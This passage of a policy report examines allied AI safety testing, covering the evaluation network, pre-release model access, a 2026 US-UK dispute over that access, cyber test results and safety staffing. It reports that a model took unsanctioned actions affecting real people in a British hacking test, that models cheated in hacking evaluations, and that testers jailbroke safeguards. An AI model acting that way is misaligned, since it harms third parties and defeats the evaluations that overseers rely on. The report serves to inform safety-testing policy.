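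Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter. One model's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the other model's hardly changed. Repetition also mattered, because on about half of the Intercode puzzles, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The testers found that five attempts were enough to remove most of the uncertainty about average scores.

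Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could produce made almost no difference, but UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. The warning is important in late 2026 because the tested models are now old, and a laboratory that copied the 2025 limit could easily underestimate a new model.

The testers' own mistakes were perhaps the most instructive part. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Agents could often get around these faults, so the faults don't explain every failure. But such mistakes could lead a government to wrongly conclude that a model is bad at hacking.

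Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) presents a smaller exercise that South Korea and Singapore have since run on agents that handle sensitive data in everyday work. The exercise followed up a problem from the larger one, where agents had struggled to recognise which data was sensitive even when nobody was attacking them.

### What the Network agreed

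In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and made Britain the Network's coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), presents the Network's new name, adopted that month, as reflecting a new focus on the science of measurement. This narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that US CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

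The members published what they had agreed in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There are eight points:

1. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start.
2. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
3. They should choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary behaviour.
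4. They should check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
7. Results should include estimates of uncertainty and hold up outside the test.
8. Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

Little of this is controversial, but much of it addresses problems the institutes had already encountered. The Singaporean maths score, for example, shows why transcripts matter, and the reading test shows why evaluators need to state their purpose.

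The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a "risk model" (an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm), what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members had published papers on three of these by their Seoul meeting in July 2026. The paper from France's institute recommends working out which decision a test will inform and starting with a cheap version. Singapore's paper covers the testing of whole products, and Canada's covers disclosure.

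### The 2026 guide to automated evaluation

The Network released its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at the Seoul meeting. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software or another model can score. It draws heavily on a NIST draft, so the United States has considerable influence on the common method even though it did not take part in two of the three joint exercises.

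An evaluator should first define the ability to be measured and check that the chosen test measures it. The test must also be hard enough to separate good models from each other, and the model should not have seen the answers in training. The Network recommends always marking every model the same way, but it allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Under this rule, the differences between the three laboratories on the reading test would be acceptable, provided each laboratory explained what it was trying to measure.

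If testers keep rewording a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, the final score may only show that the prompt fits those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the test into three parts: a handful of questions for early experiments, about 70–80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. For a 200-question test, that could mean 4, 150 and 46 questions.

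However, 46 questions give an imprecise estimate. If the model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large test doesn't need so many questions for adjustment.

The guide asks evaluators to keep a detailed record of each run:

- the version of the model, the company that hosted it and the version of the test code
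- the prompts and settings they tried, including the ones they rejected
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- the full inputs and outputs of both the tested model and the judge

They should also compare the judge's marks with human marks on a sample of answers. They should check for cheating too, since models sometimes look up the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment.

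Evaluators have to make much less of this public. They should report the uncertainty of their results, how much reasoning they allowed the model, and any signs in its output that it was responding to a test. But the guide tells them to keep the full logs rather than publish them, and it has no chapter on what a finished report should contain. That is a significant gap for allies, who will often see only the report.

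The guide also does not cover testing agents, trying to break safeguards, or measuring how much a model helps a person carry out a task such as planning a biological attack. These are among the most important tests for severe risks. The members plan to work on agents next.

### Research that allies pay for together

Joint testing mostly uses staff and computers that the institutes already have, but new safety research needs separate money. Before the Network's first meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound).

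UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project funds research on a central problem in AI safety, which is how to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its first backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered computing time. Topics range from monitoring AI systems that might resist control to the mathematics of checking work that is too complex for a person to follow.

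By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries. That is more than three times US CAISI's annual budget, although it has to last longer than a year. Most of the projects are too recent to show whether pooling the money has produced better research than separate national funds would have. Some of the backers sell the systems that the researchers study, so while their money and computing power are useful, public funders need to keep control over which projects get grants.

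These schemes pay for projects, whereas fellowships support individual researchers. Anyone can use the projects' results if the researchers publish them. This approach works well for theory and general methods but less well for research that depends on secrets.

### What allies can safely share

The most systematic study of this question is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which concerns rivals such as the United States and China and examines four risks.

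Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them safer but also more useful. Joint work might also help the partner's AI programme more than one's own. It might reveal sensitive information, such as the weak points of a country's networks, which researchers need to know to estimate the threat from AI cyberattacks. And it might give the partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

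Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety knowledge is likewise easiest to share when it can be separated from knowledge of how to build or attack a powerful system.

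Two of the four risks are smaller between allies. The United States has little reason to fear that Britain or Japan will sabotage a joint project, and it usually welcomes a stronger ally. But companies in allied countries still compete, so if an American institute shares a new way of getting better answers from a model, a French or Canadian developer might benefit. The risk of leaks to a hostile state also remains.

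Bucknall and colleagues apply their criteria to four areas of research and conclude that shared protocols and verification are the easier ones for rivals to cooperate on. Protocols include common definitions of incidents and standard ways of assessing safety frameworks. Allies can share them freely because they mostly contain common knowledge. The main danger is political, since countries often use international standards to favour their own industries. In February 2026 NIST promised that US CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and other members will presumably advocate for their own.

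Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Allies can also share this research, especially if they develop the tools in the open, where outsiders can look for backdoors. The exception is information about particular sites, since an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also learn how its security works.

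Testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot is already public, and sharing it carries little risk. A jointly owned computing centre would be riskier, because the chips used for testing could also train a dangerous model. Allies could reasonably build one, but they would need to control access and monitor how it is used.

Allies can openly share tests of factual accuracy, bias or performance in different languages, but they should share detailed tests of biological or cyber abilities much less widely, since a good test of whether a model can design a weapon also gives a weapon designer a way to measure progress. Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities are also sensitive because developers can use them to improve their products. For example, some developers have built in the instruction to think step by step, which began as a simple way to get better answers.

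Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure", under which evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous questions and working jailbreaks. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of future models' training data, where they would spoil the test.

Allies would save the most by sharing sensitive tests, but these are difficult to share. The Network's exercises have avoided this problem by using mostly public tests and downloadable models, and the repository promised in the Paris Declaration is only for non-sensitive findings. Small groups with secure facilities could share more, as Britain and the United States have done in tests of unreleased models.

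### Working on data without handing it over

Some methods let partners learn from each other's data without sharing it. The best established is federated learning. A central server sends a copy of a model to each partner, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model. The server combines the changes, sends out an improved version and repeats the process. Owkin, a French-American company, uses this method to let hospitals train medical models together without exchanging patients' records, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work*.

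In 2023 the EU and the United States agreed to support joint AI research on subjects such as extreme weather, medicine and electricity grids, partly through methods like this one. The German Marshall Fund wants to revive those parts of the agreement. They didn't cover frontier AI safety, but the same approach could help there. For example, several developers could train a shared filter that recognises attempts to make biological weapons, without showing each other their users' conversations.

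Federated learning reduces the exposure of partners' data but doesn't eliminate it. The model changes that a partner returns can reveal something about its data, and someone who combines them with other records may be able to identify individuals. Partners can add random noise to hide the details, but too much noise makes the model worse. They also have to agree on what counts as anonymous, and the rules differ between countries. A dishonest or hacked partner can also send back harmful changes, which are hard to spot when nobody else can see the data behind them.

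In a sensitive evaluation, a government may not want to show its biological test questions to a developer, and the developer may not want to hand over its model. In principle, they could put both into a sealed computing environment that runs the test and releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such environments can keep test data private.

But a score alone would not have been enough to find the errors in the Network's own exercises. The three laboratories in the 2024 pilot found their mistake by exchanging code and reading the model's replies, and the 2025 testers found the wrong file name in a transcript. A sealed test would hide that evidence, so partners would probably need to let a few trusted people from both sides read the failed attempts inside the secure environment. They would probably also need to practise first with a public model and harmless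 questions.

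## Giving allied testers access to unreleased models

The Network practised mostly on models that anyone could download. But testing is most useful before a model's release, when the developer can still fix faults or postpone the launch. At that stage the model exists only on computers the developer controls, so outside testers need the developer's permission. Among America's allies, UK AISI has had most of this pre-release access.

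### What access consists of

Allied testers may get only a few days with an unreleased model. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before its launch. A typical successful run by the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours on the same hacking test, so testers with four days have to run many attempts in parallel and have little time to repeat a test that goes wrong.

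Allied testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. The public version refuses many requests for help with hacking or weapons, which hides what the model could do for someone who stole it or got past its safeguards. This is a realistic worry, since UK AISI published an automated attack in February 2026 that breaks the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Testers still need the ordinary version to test the safeguards.

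Testers can use their time more productively if the developer explains how its safeguards work, which weaknesses it already knows about and how to get the best performance out of the model. Complete records of each run also matter, since UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

Finally, testers need a secure place to work. They can often use a model over a connection to the developer's computers, without the company handing over the weights, but their own systems still have to contain whatever the model does. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards in one British hacking test, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer allows internet access as standard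 in such tests. In October it described further security changes and acknowledged that it had more to do.

### Why access is voluntary

Neither US CAISI nor UK AISI can demand a model, so both rely on agreements with developers. These agreements let the British institute start testing within months of opening in 2023, without waiting for Parliament to pass a law about a technology that few legislators understood. Companies got free testing from specialists, some of whom knew things about weapons and cyberattacks that the companies' own staff did not. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems that the institute studied in about two years. A law might not have produced more. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the British government was still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far its AI rules should go.

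But if a company can withdraw its permission, its own government can pressure it to do so, as happened in 2026.

### The 2024 memorandum

The American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding on testing in April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they planned for their AI safety institutes to build a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information about the abilities and risks of AI models. Both governments also promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries. The British summary says the institutes would share access to models, whereas the American announcement mentions sharing only information and "capabilities".

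The institutes kept their most specific promise in November 2024, when they tested Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore. They also went further than they had promised by jointly testing two unreleased models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The wider partnerships followed, as the Network began that year and Britain has since made its own agreements with Australia and Germany. The common approach is only partly finished, as the Network's list of open questions shows. It is hard to judge whether the institutes have kept their promise to share information, because most of what they tell each other is presumably confidential.

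The memorandum did not require any company to cooperate, so the American institute had to sign separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to see their major new models before release.

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic gave both institutes access to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before releasing it on 22 October 2024. They examined its knowledge of biology, its ability to hack, write software and improve other AI models, and its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, so the work was joint mainly in its timing, subjects and published report. Both compared their results with those of earlier models, including the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

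On hacking, the two teams ranked the model differently. The Americans used public challenges, and the new Sonnet solved 32.5% of them, slightly fewer than the best earlier model, which solved 35%. The British added private challenges of their own. At the level they called "cybersecurity apprentice", Sonnet solved 36% and the best earlier model 29%. A government that saw only one team's results would have reached a different conclusion about whether Anthropic's new model was the best hacker available, depending on which team's results it saw.

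The results on software were closer. On American tasks that involved improving another AI model, Sonnet averaged 57%, where 100% matched the best human improvement, and the best earlier model averaged 48%. Sonnet solved 66% of the British software engineering tasks, against 64% for the best earlier model.

Both teams got past the safeguards. The American team succeeded in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and the British team, which also used private ones, succeeded routinely. This was probably the most useful finding for Anthropic because two teams with different methods had reached the same conclusion. The public could first read it on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release.

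The report on o1 followed in December 2024. The next joint test that UK AISI lists was of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. It found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American models. The two institutes were still working together two months before their dispute over American models began.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from press reports, and the most important ones rely on unnamed officials. The first sign of the dispute came on 9 September, when *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, left UK AISI out of the pre-release testing of one of its models. When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government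 to extend access to others, including international partners.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

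Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have complied so far, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, but it is less certain whether other models were affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, included the three models launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this. Some British work on OpenAI's models continued, since UK AISI published findings about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, although it may have done the testing earlier.

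It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) gives the same sequence but dates the request to late September, more than two weeks after the first reports that Anthropic had withheld the model. The White House may have asked Anthropic privately before then. A senior American official told Politico that the administration already had a policy of reviewing new frontier models first.

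On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again show unreleased models to UK AISI. Butcher's summary of the report names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and credits the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence than these reports that access had resumed, at least at OpenAI.

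### The American and British reasons

The official who spoke to Politico said that the United States should go first "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. This concern is reasonable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software gives its first users a head start, and a government would like to repair its own networks before anyone else can search them for flaws. According to Kommersant, President Trump made the broader political argument that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

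Britain also wants early access partly for security reasons. British hospitals, banks and ministries run much of the same software as American ones, and attackers can use an American model against them as soon as they get hold of it. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that attackers had used AI to help with a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). British ministers also disagree with Trump about whether developers should police themselves. Without early access, ministers would have to rely on what the companies and Washington chose to tell them.

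The American security argument justifies giving American testers a head start of days or perhaps weeks, but it is a poor reason for shutting Britain out until release. That could still happen if American testers go first and use the full 30 days before release that the June order allows.

Leaving Britain out also does little to reduce the largest risk of theft, which is that someone steals the models directly from the developers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop an adversarial country from doing so. However, the Mythos 5 incident shows that testing by an ally can also cause harm, and the Americans could fairly ask for proof that the institute had fixed its systems.

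### What the British test added in December

UK AISI published its results on the two Astra models on 1 December. It had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute's earlier simulations contained a weak point for models to find, but Zero Energy had none that the designers knew of.

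| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. De Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

These results support OpenAI's own assessment. OpenAI calls a model's cyber abilities "Critical" if it can attack many well-protected real systems using previously unknown flaws, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Its early tests of Astra had shown only that OpenAI could not rule out this level of ability. A company's commercial interests could bias its assessment in either direction, because a high rating can delay a launch but also advertise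 the model's power. UK AISI did not have these interests, and it used a network that OpenAI had not designed.

An allied government can also act on such a finding at home, as the NCSC did when it told organisations to reassess their defences straight away. A government institute can run the same test on competing companies' models, whereas OpenAI could not easily test its rivals' unreleased models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test models from other laboratories.

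The test results don't show what a member of the public could do with either model, because UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. The results also can't show whether American testers would have missed the danger.

### Arrangements that might last longer

No arrangement would fully protect British access from a determined American government, because the companies and most of their computers are within its jurisdiction. But some arrangements would make access harder to cut off than it was when the White House did so with a phone call.

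A contract between UK AISI and each developer could specify how many days the testers get, which versions of the model they see and what they may publish. It would remain binding after elections in either country. In September, it would have forced Anthropic to choose between breaking a contract and refusing an informal request, and the company might have refused or at least asked for a formal order. But companies would want something in return, probably a say over publication, which could leave the institute with good access and little freedom to report its findings. Contracts also usually excuse a party from obligations the law prevents it from meeting, so a formal American ban would still end access.

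A treaty would bind the American government itself. Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear weapons secrets under a 1958 agreement that has survived every change of government since. Unlike those secrets, AI models belong to companies rather than governments, so both countries would probably also need laws to make their developers take part. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a president can withdraw from many agreements anyway. The main drawbacks are the time a treaty would take and the concessions Britain would have to make to an administration that dislikes binding safety rules. Burnham is seeking a G20 deal on AI in 2027, but the G20 is poorly suited to arranging model access because China and Russia are members.

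A legal duty on developers is the only one of these options that Britain could adopt without American agreement. The government proposed one version in October, a power to inspect foreign companies. A narrower law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A legal duty would work best on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But other companies could launch late in Britain or not at all, and staff who now volunteer information might start sending everything through lawyers. If Washington then banned sharing, a developer would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. A later Parliament could also repeal the duty.

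Both governments could also test each model at the same time, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This would end the argument over who goes first, and the Americans would see British findings immediately, giving them a reason to keep the arrangement. It needs no new law and could begin with the next model. But it would give up the head start that the White House wanted for securing American networks, and both institutes would need enough staff and secure computers ready in the same few days. US CAISI, with its much smaller budget, might struggle to keep up. Simultaneous testing is also the easiest arrangement to end, since a new administration could simply stop doing it.

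Parallel testing is the most practical choice for now, and contracts would make it more reliable with fairly little added burden. The legal duty is better kept in reserve, because the threat of it encourages companies to cooperate, while using it could damage the goodwill that good testing depends on.

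## Training and exchanging safety experts

Testing a model in Washington and London at the same time takes two teams with skills that few people have. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 of the 1,100 worked on technical research. The 2025 total is rough because it adds up estimated staff numbers for known organisations in the field, and it leaves out researchers who spend only part of their time on safety.

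It is less clear where these people trained, but data on AI researchers in general offer some indication. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced the education of researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI conference. About 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, yet 42% worked in the United States. If safety research is similar, many of the best candidates come from China, whose citizens allied governments rarely trust with secrets.

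### From study to fellowship

A German who finishes a doctorate in machine learning in Toronto and wants to work on AI safety often takes a fellowship next, doing a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. One of the largest fellowships is MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London and planned for about 120 fellows in summer 2026. When MATS surveyed its first four cohorts in 2024, 78% of those who replied were doing safety research. But only 46% replied, and people who had found work in the field were probably more likely to reply.

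Anthropic runs a fellowship, and more than 40% of its first cohort later joined the company. The fellowship doesn't sponsor visas, so applicants must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. A German with a Canadian graduate work permit could take part from Toronto, but an equally good candidate in Munich without the right to work in any of the three countries could not.

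Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but together they expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the whole field a year earlier. Some fellows complete more than one programme and the field has grown since, but there are clearly far more trained beginners than jobs for them. An ally funding talent would probably do more good by paying for first jobs than by opening another fellowship.

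### The first government job

The three main government employers differ a good deal in size and pay.

| Employer | Staff | Source of the staff figure | Technical pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 200, over 100 of them technical | Its own job advert, June 2026 | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 |
| US CAISI | Budget for roughly 43 | Calculated from its funding and the cost of each employee | Up to about $195,000 on the normal federal scale |
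| EU AI Office | Over 140, more than 40 of them in the safety unit | The European Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament | About $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advert that describes the technical team as the largest team working on AI safety and security in any government. The European total comes from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and the pay range comes from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

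The American figure is only a rough guide. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that US CAISI had about $15 million to spend in the 2026 financial year, including its $10 million budget and the part of a federal technology loan it could use. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the center bought no computing. The center can also borrow staff from other agencies, but IFP considers this a piecemeal solution. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027, and IFP thinks the center needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it.

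The German's nationality affects which of these jobs she can apply for. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and will sponsor their visas, but its other jobs follow stricter civil service rules. The EU AI Office employs only EU citizens, so she qualifies but her Canadian classmates do not. American federal agencies rarely hire foreigners as employees, but NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researcher arrangements, which are probably her most realistic way into CAISI.

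Security clearance is the next obstacle. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the two lower levels of British vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, so the German could start work in London on methods for monitoring AI agents, for example, but she might have to wait years to see the most sensitive work on weapons. People who already hold a clearance are best placed to do that work, because teaching a cleared biologist how to test a model is much quicker than getting a newly arrived AI researcher cleared.

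European jobs have other drawbacks. The EU AI Office expects to fill about 40 posts in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total. Applicants must pass a general selection test and know two EU languages. Only one of the four kinds of post is for technologists, and the others are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. Still, the new posts are a large increase for the two recruiting units, which have 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

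### Moves between government and companies

Frontier developers often pay senior researchers several times what a government can. IFP argues that, to compete, US CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum, which the law allows in special cases. UK AISI's director earns between £100,000 and £162,500, and a well-paid researcher there can earn more than a newly appointed director.

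Some senior staff have left the government institutes. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. UK AISI's careers page still carries endorsements from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, but lists them as its former chief scientist and former research director. These cases don't show how many staff leave for companies each year, and not everyone who leaves a government institute joins a developer. ABC News reported that US CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. Such turnover, as well as pay, might reasonably make a researcher with a secure job elsewhere hesitate to join.

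Researchers who move from companies to government face conflict-of-interest rules. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and the EU AI Office also has conflict-of-interest rules. Many company researchers hold shares in their employer, which may be hard to sell if the company is private. The former employee who understands a model best may therefore have to stay out of its evaluation. This rule is sensible, but it reduces the value of hiring from industry. A government could reduce this problem by recruiting from several developers, so that someone with industry experience is always free to work on a given test.

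### The American visa fee

If the German takes a job with an American company, she will probably need an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. The government issues up to 85,000 a year under a cap, mostly through a lottery that employers enter on workers' behalf. Employers used to pay about $2,000 to $5,000 in fees. In September 2025, President Trump ordered them to pay $100,000 with each new application (White House, *H-1B FAQ*, 2025).

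Judges have disagreed about whether President Trump could impose the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. A court in Washington ruled for the government in December 2025 (National Law Review), but on 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck down the fee as a tax that Congress had not authorised. An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A California judge has since vacated the policies behind the fee on procedural grounds (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

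In September 2026, Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B visa fee order for another year, and his officials have proposed a permanent fee of $103,265 (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). An employer planning to hire in 2027 therefore can't be sure what a visa will cost.

The $100,000 H-1B fee seems to have discouraged many employers. Lottery applications fell 38% in a year, from 343,981 to 211,600 (Fortune, 2026), though some of the drop may be because the government also changed the lottery to favour better-paid workers. Applications still far exceeded visas, so the total number of foreign recruits did not have to fall. *$100K H-1B Entry Fee Did Not Reduce H-1B Visas*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours lower immigration, makes this point and estimates that employers paid the fee fewer than a hundred times.

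The larger effect was on who could come. The fee did not generally apply to foreigners already in the United States on student visas. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimates that about 60% of applications were for workers abroad, who were subject to it. The German would have avoided the fee if she had studied in Boston instead of Toronto. Her nationality also matters, because Canadians in many professions can work in the United States under the North American trade agreement and Australians have their own visa category, but Britons, Germans and Japanese have no equivalent. Researchers with outstanding records can apply for a different visa, but few qualify early in their careers.

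Rich AI companies have coped well with the $100,000 fee for H-1B visas. *Trump’s $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026) reports that some of the 30 most valuable American start-ups hired more H-1B workers after the fee took effect, which employment experts attribute to the race for AI talent. A company with billions of dollars can afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a safety charity with a staff of 15 usually can't. *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a government estimate that the new fee would paralyse 76% of small businesses. The proposed fee would cover only visas that count towards the annual cap, so unlike the original fee, it would spare universities and many research non-profits.

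In AI safety, the fee probably pushed experts towards the largest developers more than it kept them out of the United States. That makes it harder for outside groups to check those developers' work.

### What Britain, the EU and Canada offered

America's allies saw an opportunity in 2025, as the administration was also cutting research grants.

| Scheme | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK Global Talent Fund (June 2025) | £54 million over five years | Relocation and research costs for about 60 to 80 researchers |
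| EU "Choose Europe" (May 2025) | €500 million for 2025–2027 | Longer and larger grants, with extra money for researchers who move to Europe |
| Canada's talent strategy (November 2025) | C$1.7 billion over more than a decade | Recruitment of over 1,000 researchers, alongside a promised faster route for H-1B holders |

The Canadian scheme is by far the largest, at about C$1.7 million per researcher, although much of that money pays for laboratories and assistants. Canada also had reason to expect interest from H-1B holders, because when it offered them 10,000 work permits in July 2023, it received enough applications to fill the quota within two days. But a permit is an inexpensive precaution for somebody worried about losing an American job, and many applicants may never have moved.

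All three schemes cover many fields of science and none has a target for AI safety, so their effect on AI safety researchers is unknown. Good overall results would not show it either, because a cancer specialist who moves from Houston to Lyon counts as a success for "Choose Europe" but does not help test AI models. The schemes also mainly fund universities, which usually have no access to unreleased models. UK AISI's willingness to sponsor visas is a more direct way to bring foreign experts into safety work, because it comes with a job and models to test.

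### Staff exchanges that may not have happened

A secondment, or temporary posting to another organisation, would avoid some of these problems. The German could keep her job at the EU AI Office, spend six months at UK AISI and return with what she had learned. Governments have liked this idea since at least April 2024, when the U.S. Department of Commerce promised "expert personnel exchanges" in the headline of its announcement of the US-UK memorandum. The body of the announcement committed the two institutes only to "exploring" such exchanges, and it is not publicly known whether any took place.

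Britain and Canada announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024. When they renewed it in October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) again spoke of "exploring staff exchanges". If an exchange programme had already been running, the document would presumably have described it. The clearest known move between allied institutions was an ordinary job change by Friederike Grosse-Holz, who, according to Transformer, left UK AISI for the EU AI Office's safety unit. Transformer also names recruits to the unit from Oxford and Google.

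There are good practical reasons for the lack of exchanges. Losing one experienced tester for six months noticeably affects a team of 40. The visitor needs a security clearance from the host country, unless it accepts the one from home, and both employers must agree on what the visitor may report back. Companies may also object to a foreign official seeing their unreleased models.

Politics has made such exchanges harder with the United States. Reuters reported that the US commerce secretary had invited two White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage US CAISI. A UK AISI tester posted there would work partly for Cairncross, whose office asked developers in September to keep new models from UK AISI.

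A first exchange could avoid most of these obstacles by involving no secret information. Two testers could swap places for three months to work on evaluations of AI agents, using models that anyone can download. Their home institutes would keep paying them, and neither tester would need high-level clearance. The exchange would be a modest start, but each institute would then have someone who knew how the other worked and whom to call there when their results disagreed.

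### Whether moving experts helps

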